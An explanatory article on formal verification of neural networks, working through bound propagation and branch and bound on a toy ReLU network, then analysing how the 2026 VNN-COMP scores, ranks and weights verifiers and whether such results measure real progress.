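# Verification competitions and proof metrics as milestones for provable-safety research

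## What does it mean to prove something about a neural network?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system has a stated property for every input in a stated range. Engineers first used it on hardware and conventional software, and researchers have since extended it to neural networks. A neural network's behaviour comes from numerical weights set in training, and nobody can check the network by reading them.

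A property, or specification, is a precise statement of what a system must do for every input in a stated set. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) takes its properties from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The prototype's 45 small networks take in the position, heading and speed of a nearby aircraft and score five possible pieces of advice. One property is that a network must never rate "clear of conflict" as the best advice when the other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost dead ahead and closing fast. Infinitely many situations fit that description, so testing could not rule out a fault between the tested points, even though engineers had earlier run the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues proved the property for all 42 networks to which it applied, in just under eight hours of total computing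 time.

Such results belong to provable-safety research, which seeks mathematical guarantees about AI systems or their outputs, such as program code. In its most ambitious version, the guaranteed-safe-AI framework, researchers would prove an AI system safe relative to a formal description of its environment. Researchers have so far proved much narrower results about neural networks, but these results can be counted, which matters to anyone paying for research.

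### Milestones, and what there is to count

Funders want to know before a programme ends whether it is working. DARPA, the US defence research agency, asks eight questions about every proposed programme, using a list written by its former director George Heilmeier. The eighth, as given in DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism*, is what mid-term and final "exams" will check for success. According to The Learning Agency's *Does the Heilmeier Catechism Need a 2.0*, many agencies modelled on DARPA have used the same list to choose programmes. Such an exam needs a result that an outsider can mark and that the research team cannot reinterpret as a pass afterwards.

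Proofs seem well suited to serve as research milestones. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a neural network has a given property or to find an input that violates it. For a fixed network, property and time limit, it either produces an answer or does not. A proof also covers inputs that nobody has thought of yet, including those that attackers will choose in the future. Funders can make the task harder by asking for a larger network, a wider set of inputs or a shorter running time. The main weakness is that a proof establishes only the property it states, so a count of proofs is only as useful as the properties proved.

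Four measures recur in this field. The most direct is the number of instances verified. An instance consists of one network, one property and one time limit, which are given to a verifier together. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a handwritten-digit classifier with one image, one robustness threshold and one timeout.

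The number of instances "solved" usually includes refutations as well as proofs, so a high count can mean that the property mostly holds or that it mostly fails. In *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, König (2025) ran three verifiers that use graphics processors (GPUs) on 2,500 instances built from small colour photographs. At least one verifier settled 2,364 of them, with 102 proofs and 2,262 violations of the property. On 2,500 instances with handwritten digits, there were 2,180 proofs and 128 violations.

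Certified radius and certified accuracy describe how much disturbance a classifier provably tolerates. Both depend on local robustness, which means that a classifier's answer stays the same for all small changes to a given input. The perturbation radius, ε, is the maximum size of those changes. The certified radius is the largest ε for which a method proves local robustness at an input. A verifier can estimate it by testing different values of ε. For one ACAS Xu input, Katz and colleagues proved robustness at 0.025 and found a counterexample at 0.05, so the true limit lies between the two. Other methods, such as randomized smoothing, obtain a radius from statistics on the network's answers to noisy copies of the input.

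Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that a method proves locally robust at a fixed radius. If a network labels 90 of 100 images correctly and a verifier proves robustness for 60 of those 90, the certified accuracy at that radius is 60%. For each of the other 30 correctly labeled images, the verifier either found a change within the radius that alters the label or could not determine whether one exists.

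Proof coverage is mainly a software measure of how much of a system's code or behaviour its proved properties constrain. A proof can cover all of the code without fully constraining the behaviour. For example, a programmer might write a proof that covers every line of a sorting routine and shows that the output is always in ascending order, but a routine that discards its input and returns an empty list would also have that property.

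The last measure is a verifier's rank in a competition. VNN-COMP, held annually since 2020, runs verifiers on shared sets of instances and ranks them by points. The ranking compares verifiers with one another in a given year and does not measure how safe any network is.

### Properties, counterexamples and verifiers

*First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition* (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023) states the verification problem in general form. Given a network N, a set φ of inputs and a set ψ of acceptable outputs, the property is that N(x) lies in ψ for every x in φ. A counterexample is an x in φ with N(x) outside ψ.

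A verifier checks whether a property has a counterexample. The two definite answers are "sat" (satisfiable), meaning that one exists, and "unsat", meaning that none does, so the property is proved. Newcomers tend to read these the wrong way round.

Local robustness has the same form. An image classifier computes a score for each class and picks the highest. If x is the original image and t its correct class, φ contains every image x′ in which each pixel differs from its value in x by at most ε, and ψ contains every output in which class t has the highest score. Each pixel can change independently, so φ is a box with one dimension per pixel. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels, the box has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, about 10²³⁶, and φ also includes every point inside it.

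Many programs search such boxes for inputs that fool the network. Finding one disproves the property, and anyone can check the counterexample by running the network on it. Brix and colleagues stress that a failed search doesn't establish whether the property holds. Proving it requires an argument that covers every input in the box.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a property as proved when it is false. It is complete if it always reaches a definite answer when given enough time. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes this distinction as the most important way to classify verification methods from a safety perspective. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answers "unknown" to every question is sound. Useful methods that are sound but incomplete give definite answers to some questions and run quickly. Complete methods are slower because they must settle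 every question.

### Bounding a very small network

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the previous layer's outputs by its weights, adds up the results and a constant, and applies an activation function to the sum. In a ReLU network, that function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(v) = max(0, v), so a neuron outputs its sum unchanged if the sum is positive and outputs 0 if it is negative. The neuron is called active in the first case and inactive in the second.

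If the state of every neuron is fixed across a box of inputs, the network is a linear function on that box, and standard methods quickly find its largest value. Verification is harder when a neuron is active for some inputs in the box and inactive for others. Such a neuron is undecided (the technical papers say "unstable").

A network with one input and two hidden neurons is enough to show how verifiers cope. Let x range over [−1, 1], let

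z = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1),

and let the property be z ≤ 0.6. A sketch settles this by hand. For x below 0 both neurons output 0, so z = 0. From 0 to 0.5 only the first neuron is active and z = x. Beyond 0.5 both are active and z = 1 − x, which falls back to 0. The maximum is 0.5, at x = 0.5, and the property is true. Nobody can draw that sketch for a network with thousands of neurons and hundreds of inputs, so a verifier has to get there by bound propagation: computing, layer by layer, limits on the values the network can produce.

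The crudest limits are intervals. The first neuron receives x, which is between −1 and 1, so its output is between 0 and 1. The second receives 2x − 1, which is between −3 and 1, so its output is also between 0 and 1. Since z is the first output minus the second, z is at most 1 − 0 = 1. This bound is correct but too loose to prove z ≤ 0.6, because it treats the two neurons independently. The first outputs 1 only at x = 1, and the second outputs 0 only when x is at most 0.5, so no single input produces both.

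Linear relaxation keeps the connection. Each neuron now gets two straight lines, one that is never below its output and one that is never above it, and because the lines are functions of the input, the verifier can add and subtract them before it looks for the worst case. For a neuron with a known state the two lines coincide with the ReLU and the verifier loses nothing. For an undecided neuron, whose sum v ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, *Beta-CROWN* (2021) sets out the usual choice:

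- above, the line u(v − l)/(u − l), which joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph;
- below, the line αv, where the slope α can be any number from 0 to 1.

Every slope in that range gives a valid lower line, so the verifier is free to pick the one that helps most.

In the example the first neuron has l = −1 and u = 1, and its upper line is (x + 1)/2. The second neuron enters z with a minus sign, so an upper limit on z needs that neuron's lower line, α(2x − 1). Together they give

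z ≤ (x + 1)/2 − α(2x − 1) = (1/2 − 2α)x + 1/2 + α.

The right-hand side is a straight line in x, so its largest value lies at one end of the range. That value is 1 − α if α is at most 1/4, and 3α if α is at least 1/4. The best slope is therefore 1/4, which removes x from the formula and gives z ≤ 0.75.

The limit depends heavily on the slope. With α = 0 it is 1, no better than intervals, and with α = 1 it is 3, which is worse. An older method, DeepPoly, sets each slope to 0 or 1 by a rule of thumb, so it would not improve on intervals here. Its successor, α-CROWN, tunes the slopes. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) describes how α-CROWN computes an interval for every layer, forms the linear bounds, then adjusts the slopes by gradient descent to tighten the final bound, and repeats for a set number of rounds.

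Even the best slope leaves the limit at 0.75, above the required 0.6. Further tuning can't help, because the relaxed problem includes a point that the real network never reaches, where x = 0.5, the first neuron outputs 0.75 and the second outputs 0. In the real network, the first neuron outputs 0.5 when x = 0.5. The verifier has neither a proof nor a counterexample, so a sound but incomplete method stops here and reports "unknown".

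These methods are still valuable because they need little computation. For a fixed number of passes, the computation grows linearly with the number of weights, as *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains, and the bounds remain sound no matter how loose they are.

### Branch and bound

To get a definite answer, the verifier must reduce the slack. When the bounds cannot settle a question, branch and bound does this by splitting the question into smaller ones and bounding each separately.

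Split the example at x = 0, the point where the first neuron changes state. On [−1, 0] that neuron is inactive. The second receives values between −3 and −1, so it is inactive too, and z = 0 throughout. On [0, 1] the first neuron is active and outputs exactly x, so the gap under its upper line has gone. The second is still undecided, and the bound becomes

z ≤ x − α(2x − 1) = (1 − 2α)x + α.

With α = 1/2 this gives z ≤ 0.5. Both halves satisfy z ≤ 0.6 and together cover every allowed input, so the property is proved. The limit of 0.5 is also the true maximum, so the verifier could never have proved z ≤ 0.4, and a search around x = 0.5 would have found a counterexample.

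The proof succeeded even though the second neuron stayed undecided. This is typical, and it makes branch and bound practical, because a verifier splits only until the bounds are good enough. Better bounds therefore mean fewer splits. On the same example, a verifier that used only intervals and halved every piece it could not settle would finish with six pieces instead of two, most of them near the peak at 0.5.

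Splitting on neuron states can create combinations that no input produces. In the example, the first neuron is inactive only for x ≤ 0 and the second is active only for x > 0.5, so no input makes the first inactive and the second active. Such contradictions are obvious in a network this small but not in a deep one. *Fast and Complete* (2020), which put fast bound propagation inside branch and bound, showed that bound propagation alone does not detect them and so cannot make the search complete. A verifier needs an extra check, for instance with a linear-programming solver.

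Linear programs are accurate but slow, and hard to run in bulk on a GPU. β-CROWN reduced the need for them by building each split into the bound. If a branch assumes that some neuron's sum is non-negative, the verifier can add a multiple β of that assumption to its linear formula and tune β along with the slopes. Thousands of subproblems then become large matrix multiplications, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won VNN-COMP 2026, combines these methods. It can also split the box of inputs instead of the neurons, and can process tens of thousands of sub-boxes at a time on one GPU, according to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026).

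Choosing which neuron to split next is a research topic of its own. A poor choice doubles the work and barely tightens the bounds, while a good one removes much of the slack at once. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) therefore treats this choice as the factor that determines how far verification can scale.

### Why large networks are hard

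The states of n undecided neurons can combine in at most 2ⁿ ways. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so an exhaustive search could have to check 2³⁰⁰ cases, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. In practice, choosing splits well avoids nearly all of them. Whether any method can do this on every verification problem is a question for complexity theory.

Katz and colleagues showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" has short evidence that a computer can check quickly. Here the question is whether a counterexample to the property exists, and the evidence is the counterexample itself. An NP-complete question is among the hardest in NP because a fast method for all its cases would yield a fast method for every question in the class.

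The proof builds a logic puzzle out of neurons. The puzzle is 3-SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses, each of the form "a or b or c", where any of the three may be negated. Write true as 1 and false as 0. Then 1 − a is the negation of a, and

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

is 0 when a, b and c are all 0, and 1 as soon as any of them is 1. One ReLU thus computes one clause. Add up the results for all k clauses, and ask a verifier to prove that the total never reaches k. A counterexample is precisely an assignment that satisfies every clause. A few more ReLUs keep the inputs close to 0 or 1, so that the network cannot satisfy a clause with a half-true variable.

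Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired gaps in this argument without disputing its conclusion. One gap was the claim that a counterexample is always short enough to check quickly, since a real number can have infinitely many digits. Their repair instead uses a list of which neurons are active as the evidence to check. Given that list, the question reduces to a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly. The difficulty comes from the number of ReLUs. If that number stays below a fixed limit, verification takes polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. If it can grow, the problem is NP-hard even with a single hidden layer and a single output, so using shallow networks does not avoid the difficulty in general.

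The number of inputs also matters. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is linear within each one. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) report in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that the number of regions grows no faster than n^((ℓ−1)d) for a network with ℓ layers, d inputs and up to n neurons in each hidden layer, so depth and the number of inputs are both in the exponent. ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, while even a small image has hundreds. Froese and colleagues also conclude that checking region after region is essentially the best possible method, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that 3-SAT needs exponential time.

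The hypothesis turned out to be false. In October 2026 OpenAI, and then Anthropic, published algorithms that solve 3-SAT in less than exponential time. NP-completeness does not depend on the hypothesis, but there is no longer a standard reason to believe that NP-complete problems require exponential time.

Nothing has changed so far for people who run verifiers. The new method covers 3-SAT and its close relatives but not NP problems in general, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow pointed out in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). OpenAI's version has no practical use even on 3-SAT. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that it remains an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. It is still unknown whether NP-complete problems have polynomial-time algorithms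 (the P versus NP question).

Particular networks can be easier to verify than the worst case, but the ACAS Xu experiments show that proofs can still require a lot of computation. Katz and colleagues observed that splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs was often enough to determine the states of the others. For the first property they tested, their program's nested splits went 47 deep on average, out of a possible 300. Proving that property on 41 networks still took more than 1.5 million splits and about four and a half days of total computing time, and the program ran out of time on the remaining four.

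The size of the input set had an even stronger effect. For one of the five inputs that Katz and colleagues tested for local robustness, a proof took 6 seconds at radius 0.01 and 14,560 seconds, just over four hours, at radius 0.1 on the same network. The choice of radius and time limit therefore largely determines the score. With a one-hour limit, this input would count as verified at the smaller radius and "unknown" at the larger one, although the property is true at both.

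## How does VNN-COMP turn proofs into a ranking?

Every year, VNN-COMP sets common networks, properties and time limits so that researchers can compare verifiers. According to its website, the competition grew out of a 2019 workshop at the spring symposia of AAAI, a scientific society for AI research. The organisers presented the results of the seventh edition at the Symposium on AI Verification in Lisbon on 24 July 2026. Eleven teams entered 13 verifiers.

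### Organisers, money and timetable

Most of the competition's organisers build verifiers themselves. Six of the 2026 report's nine authors belong to teams that competed. The two general chairs, Taylor Johnson of Vanderbilt University and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University, each worked on two of the 13 entries. The organisers run every verifier through an automated system and publish the scoring scripts and raw results, so outsiders can recompute the ranking.

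Two companies, SafeIntelligence and MathWorks, paid for the computing in 2026, according to Ladner and colleagues. MathWorks sells MATLAB, which two entries need. The organisers also acknowledge research grants from DARPA, the US Air Force, the US National Science Foundation and the German Research Foundation.

*VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026), sent out in February, set a schedule of final rules by 1 May, new benchmarks by 8 May, a benchmark vote on 29 May and finished verifiers by 30 June. But teams were still proposing benchmarks in June and submitted their verifiers in mid-July.

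Entrants know which benchmarks they will face before they submit their code, and many tune their settings for each one. To stop them from tuning to individual instances, the organisers ask benchmark proposers for a program that generates instances from a random seed. In 2025, teams had to choose their settings before the final test sets became public (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

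### Shared formats

Every verifier has to read the same files. Since 2021, the competition has used ONNX, a common file format for neural networks, and VNN-LIB, a language for specifying the properties to be verified.

A VNN-LIB file describes what a counterexample would look like. Suppose a classifier with three classes should assign class 0 to every input in a small box. The file gives a lower and an upper limit for each input variable (X0, X1 and so on). It also adds the condition "Y1 ≥ Y0 or Y2 ≥ Y0", where Y0, Y1 and Y2 are the scores of the three classes. If no input meets all these conditions, the answer is "unsat" and the classifier is robust on the box.

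The first version of the language had no precise grammar, so different verifiers accepted different variants of it. It also assumed one network with one input and one output, so benchmark proposers needed workarounds. In one benchmark, a controller steers an aircraft along a taxiway, and the property to verify relates the network's output to its input. Version 1.0 could not express such a property, so the proposers added a connection that copies the inputs into the outputs. Another benchmark checks whether predictions for a power grid obey physical constraints, some of which involve sines and cosines. Its proposers built the constraints into the network.

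*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement that can express much more. A file can now declare several networks, or several copies of one network, each with several inputs and outputs. A file can also refer to values in a network's hidden layers, which would help express properties of the attention mechanism in transformers. Arithmetic remains limited to addition, subtraction and multiplication, so the power-grid benchmark still needs its workaround.

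A network f is monotonic if x ≤ x′ always implies f(x) ≤ f(x′), so a verifier checking this property has to reason about two runs of the same network at once. Under VNN-LIB 1.0, researchers merged two copies of the network into one file. The verifier then could not reuse bounds from one copy on the other, and it checked a file that nobody would deploy. In version 2.0, researchers can instead declare the second network "equal to" the first. A similar declaration covers two networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining.

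The new version also requires authors to state what type of numbers a network uses. Deployed networks compute with limited precision, but many verifiers treat them as exact functions on the real numbers. An author can declare a specific type, such as 32-bit floating point, or the type "real", which explicitly allows verifiers to make that simplification.

Giving VNN-LIB an exact meaning was harder, because its properties refer to ONNX files and ONNX has no formal definition of what its files compute. Roy and colleagues avoided this problem by listing the minimum that any network format must supply and defining VNN-LIB in terms of that list. A new release of ONNX then requires a new entry on the ONNX side but no change to VNN-LIB. They also wrote the whole standard in Agda, a proof assistant, to check that it is consistent.

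Proposers adopted the new version quickly. In 2026 every benchmark in the regular track came in both versions, and four others came only in version 2.0. The organisers want to drop version 1.0 in 2027.

### Hardware, time limits and the vote

Some verifiers need a GPU and others need many ordinary processor cores, so the organisers equalise hardware costs. Each team picks one of three types of Amazon cloud server: 8 virtual cores with an older GPU, 32 with a newer GPU, or 64 with no GPU. In 2026, ten verifiers ran on the server with the newer GPU and three on the one without a GPU. Those three finished ninth, eleventh and twelfth, although PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, had come third without a GPU in 2025.

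Proposers set a time limit for each instance. The limits within a benchmark may total at most six hours, which allows, for example, 100 instances of 3.6 minutes each. The organisers do not seem to enforce this strictly, since two benchmarks in the 2026 regular track have limits that total 11.5 and 15 hours. Verifiers take from about 1 second to 11 seconds to start, so the organisers measure start-up times on trivial networks and adjust the limits.

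Participating teams vote on which benchmarks count toward the ranking. Since 2024 the competition has had a regular track, for benchmarks that at least half of the teams vote for, and an extended track, for those with at least one vote. Each track has its own ranking, and the regular track's ranking determines a verifier's place.

*The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) reports eight teams and 20 benchmarks across both tracks. The 2025 competition had seven ranked verifiers, 16 regular benchmarks and 9 extended ones. In 2026, the regular track grew to 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, and the extended track had 6 benchmarks with 245 instances. All four benchmarks that existed only in VNN-LIB 2.0 were in the extended track, so the most novel properties did not affect the main ranking.

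Entrants also propose many of the benchmarks. The team behind α,β-CROWN, the winner, proposed or co-proposed seven of the 24 in the regular track, but on three of those seven another verifier scored higher.

### A typical benchmark: ACAS Xu

The competition still includes the 45 ACAS Xu networks from Katz and colleagues' experiments, each with 300 neurons. Verifiers check the first four of the benchmark's ten properties on all 45 networks and each of the other six on a single network, which makes 4 × 45 + 6 = 186 instances. A limit of 116 seconds per instance fills the six hours almost exactly.

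In 2026, three tools each settled all 186 instances of the ACAS Xu benchmark, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples: α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck, a newcomer that its developers wrote with an AI coding assistant. All three received the full score, so ACAS Xu did not affect how they ranked against each other.

### From answers to points

A verifier gets 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample. It gets nothing if it runs out of time, crashes or answers "unknown", and loses 150 points for a wrong answer.

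For most instances, nobody knows the right answer in advance. If one verifier answers "sat" and another "unsat", the organisers count the "sat" answer as wrong unless its verifier supplies a counterexample they can confirm. A verifier that answers "unsat" doesn't have to supply anything, and its answer stands unless a rival produces a valid counterexample.

Under the early rules, described in the README of VNN-COMP's *vnncomp2021 results*, a majority vote among the verifiers settled disagreements, and the fastest correct answer earned a bonus of 2 points and the second fastest 1. On one ACAS Xu instance, a verifier called nnenum took 6.4 seconds and earned 12 points, the runner-up took 10.5 seconds and earned 11, and α,β-CROWN took 64.8 seconds and earned 10. Small timing errors could therefore change scores. After the 2021 results presentation, the organisers had to correct the start-up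 measurements for one entry because an error of a few seconds had cost it points. They raised the penalty for wrong answers after 2022 and dropped the speed bonus in 2025.

The organisers then convert each verifier's points on a benchmark into a score out of 100:

score = 100 × (points) / (most points that any verifier earned on this benchmark).

The final result is the sum of these scores. Suppose verifiers P and Q compete on benchmark A, which has 10 instances, and benchmark B, which has 100.

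| | Benchmark A | Benchmark B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 8 correct: 80 points, score 100 | 90 correct, 2 wrong: 600 points, score 75 | 175 |
| Q | 5 correct: 50 points, score 62.5 | 80 correct: 800 points, score 100 | 162.5 |

P wins although Q has more points overall, 850 to 680, because both benchmarks carry the same weight and one instance in A is therefore worth far more than one in B. The same happens in the real competition. In 2026 the smallest regular benchmark had 12 instances and the largest had 1,080. The best verifiers solved all of them, so one answer was worth 8.3 points of the final score on the smallest benchmark and 0.09 on the largest, a ratio of 90 to 1.

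Two wrong answers reduced P's score on benchmark B by a quarter. If P had given six wrong answers, it would have had 900 − 900 = 0 points. Further wrong answers would not have lowered its score, because a verifier with negative points on a benchmark receives a score of 0. This floor is not in the rules, but it appears in the detailed results. NeuralSAT, a verifier from George Mason University, has −3,270 points and a score of 0 on a sentence-classification benchmark called safeNLP.

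VNN-COMP rewards answers that nobody has refuted, and some of these don't rest on a proof. The penalty for wrong answers deters some guessing, but a guess still gains points on average if it has more than a 15 in 16 chance (about 94%) of being right. One 2026 entry, SobolBox, works roughly this way. It estimates the range of a network's outputs by sampling and optimisation, and answers "unsat" if that range contains no violation. Its team calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox still earned the full 100 on two benchmarks, where no rival refuted any of its answers. On a third, two wrong answers wiped out the points from 19 correct ones.

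### The 2026 standings

Ladner and colleagues report the following results for the regular track. The last column also includes "sat" answers without a valid counterexample.

| Place | Verifier | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Incorrect or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
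| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | 1149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| 6 | CORA | 1055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| 7 | Bright | 1000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| 10 | ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| 13 | Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

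The maximum score is 2,400. α,β-CROWN settled 94% of all instances. It also won the extended track, scoring 600 out of 600 against Vibecheck's 574.

The 65-point gap between the top two tools comes from a handful of benchmarks. On a traffic-sign benchmark, α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples and Vibecheck found 22, a difference that accounts for 39 of the 65 points. Vibecheck scored higher on SoundnessBench, although it settled only 53 of the 60 instances correctly and α,β-CROWN settled 59. α,β-CROWN got the remaining instance wrong, and the penalty left it with 440 points to Vibecheck's 530, which reduced its score for the benchmark from 100 to 83.

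A tool's score on each benchmark also depends on how well its best rival does. On a benchmark of small vision transformers (image classifiers that use the attention mechanism), ACT, which came tenth overall, answered "unsat" on all 200 instances. The next best tool, α,β-CROWN, did so on 123 and scored 61.5. Without ACT, the same 123 answers would have scored 100. The benchmark's proposers had already removed the instances for which they could find counterexamples, so a wrong "unsat" would be hard for a rival to expose.

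NeuralSAT finished fourth despite giving 94 incorrect or unsupported answers. All of them fell on two benchmarks, 86 on safeNLP and 8 on SoundnessBench, and the floor at zero limited the points it lost. On safeNLP, its 963 correct answers earned 9,630 points. The penalties for 65 bad answers were enough to cancel these, so the other 21 did not lower its score. If NeuralSAT had answered "unknown" in all 94 cases, it would have scored about 89 on safeNLP and 51 on SoundnessBench, and its total of roughly 1,866 would have put it ahead of PyRAT in third place. Without the floor, it would have lost another 206 points and still finished fourth.

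A verifier's ranking also depends on how many benchmarks it can handle, since it scores zero on any that it misses. Bright solved 2,048 instances, more than NNV (1,991) and CORA (1,776), but finished behind both. It supports only some types of network and appears in 11 benchmarks, compared with 19 for NNV and 13 for CORA.

### A competition without a ranking

VNN-COMP tests what a network outputs for a given set of inputs. When a network controls a machine, its output changes the machine's state, which becomes the network's next input. ARCH-COMP, a group of friendly competitions attached to a workshop on verifying physical systems, has a category for such control loops. The category ran for the eighth time in 2026. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) write in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* that the aim is to survey what verifiers can do, not to rank them. Results are given in tables that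 list each instance as verified, falsified or unknown, with the time taken, and there are no points or penalties.

In one of its 12 benchmarks, a network controls a car's acceleration while the car ahead brakes suddenly. The verifier must show that the distance stays safe for five seconds, for every starting position and speed within given ranges. The network makes a new decision every tenth of a second, so the proof covers 50 consecutive decisions and the motion of both cars between them. Any slack in the bounds after one step enlarges the set of states that the verifier must consider at the next. All four participating verifiers solved this benchmark, taking between 0.1 and 3.2 seconds.

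Longer chains of decisions are much harder to verify. Another network balances a pole on a moving cart and makes 500 decisions in ten seconds. Only CORA obtained a proof, and only after shrinking the range of starting states to 40% of its original width in each dimension. No verifier solved the spacecraft docking benchmark, which has a non-linear safety condition.

The category has its own collision-avoidance benchmark, VerticalCAS, which is related to ACAS Xu. Nine small networks advise a pilot to climb or descend, and the property is that the two aircraft never come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other during ten time steps. This property is closer to passenger safety than a condition on the network's scores. Whether it holds depends on the starting conditions and the model of the pilot as well as on the networks. If the pilot always chooses the middle of the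 permitted accelerations, the property holds at initial vertical speeds of −19.5 and −22.5 feet per second but not at −25.5 or −28.5. If the pilot always makes the worst permitted choice, it holds only at −19.5.

A ranking would be hard to justify here because the verifiers don't all solve the same problem. One of them, immrax, models the network as adjusting the controls continuously instead of at intervals. It found a violation on a single-pendulum benchmark, while the other three verifiers proved the property for the original version.

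The controllers are also small, with at most about a thousand neurons. Sasaki and colleagues reused all 12 benchmarks and the hardware from 2025, so the two years are directly comparable. The set of solved instances hardly changed. The main improvement was speed. JuliaReach cut its time on one benchmark from 232 seconds to 66, and on another from 40 minutes to 14. The category still has no counterpart to VNN-LIB, and its proposers write specifications as plain text.

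## Do better competition results mean that verification has advanced?

Neural network verifiers have improved a great deal since VNN-COMP began, but the competition's totals and scores are a poor measure of how much. The benchmarks change every year, and a score compares a verifier only with that year's rivals. Comparisons that hold the problem fixed give better evidence.

### Old problems that became easy

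ACAS Xu is the best benchmark for comparison because its networks and properties have stayed the same since 2017. Katz and colleagues needed about four and a half days of computing time for their first property and left four of the 45 networks unsettled. In 2026 PyRAT proved the same property on all 45 in about 75 seconds, not counting start-up, according to timings from Ladner and colleagues.

PyRAT used a GPU, so part of the gain comes from hardware. The verifier nnenum is a fairer comparison because it ran on a server without a GPU. It proved the property on all 45 networks in about eight minutes. That is less than nine core-hours, even if all 64 of the server's virtual cores were busy the whole time, compared with more than 100 hours in 2017. Faster processors alone are unlikely to explain a gap that large.

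Verifiers also handle many more kinds of network. In 2020 the benchmarks covered image classification and control. By 2026 they also included networks that detect objects, recognise malware, estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts and predict power flows in a grid. Brix and colleagues report that the largest network in 2020 had 855,600 parameters (the weights and constants set in training). By 2022 the largest was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million.

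Brix and colleagues' review of the first three competitions also listed what verifiers still did badly. One open problem was proving properties of VGG16 when many pixels can change at once. In 2026 α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties in the VGG16 benchmark, which its proposer designed to range from changes to one pixel to changes across the whole image. Another problem was mid-sized image classifiers with 100 or 200 classes, where α,β-CROWN has now settled 80% of the instances in one benchmark and 89% in another. The review also found little work on tasks other than classification. In 2026 α,β-CROWN proved 66 of 72 properties of an object detector, although the benchmark's proposers had replaced most of the original detector with a much smaller network.

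Their remaining item was small networks whose training did little to make them verifiable, and these are still hard to verify. The vision transformers in the 2026 competition have only about 70,000 parameters each, and α,β-CROWN left 77 of their 200 instances unsettled.

### Why network size is a poor yardstick

The largest network grew about 160-fold between 2020 and 2022 but has not grown since. VGG16 is still the largest network whose size Ladner and colleagues list. Progress may have continued after 2022 anyway, because size is only loosely related to difficulty. The table gives α,β-CROWN's 2026 results on eight benchmarks, ordered by the size of their largest network.

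| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Instances | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP (sentences) | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CORA (small images) | 575,000–1.1 million | 784–3,072 | 180 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
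| Tiny ImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Two-level lattice | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The vision transformers have roughly 1,900 times fewer parameters than VGG16, yet α,β-CROWN did far worse on them. The lattice networks, by contrast, have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, so even SobolBox, which relies on sampling, got the full score on them.

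A team could therefore easily meet a milestone such as "verify a network with a billion parameters" without advancing verification much, by choosing a network with few inputs or a property that allows only tiny changes to the input. To prevent this, the milestone would have to specify the input set and the property as well as the network.

### What the total counts

α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the 2026 regular track, or 94%, but it proved the property in only 59%. Its other answers were counterexamples, so a funder who reads "94% solved" as "94% proved safe" would be badly wrong.

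Small networks also make up a large share of the total. safeNLP supplies 32% of all instances, and each of its networks has a single hidden layer of 128 neurons. VGG16 supplies about half a percent. Five benchmarks whose networks all have at most about 35,000 parameters together account for 43% of the instances.

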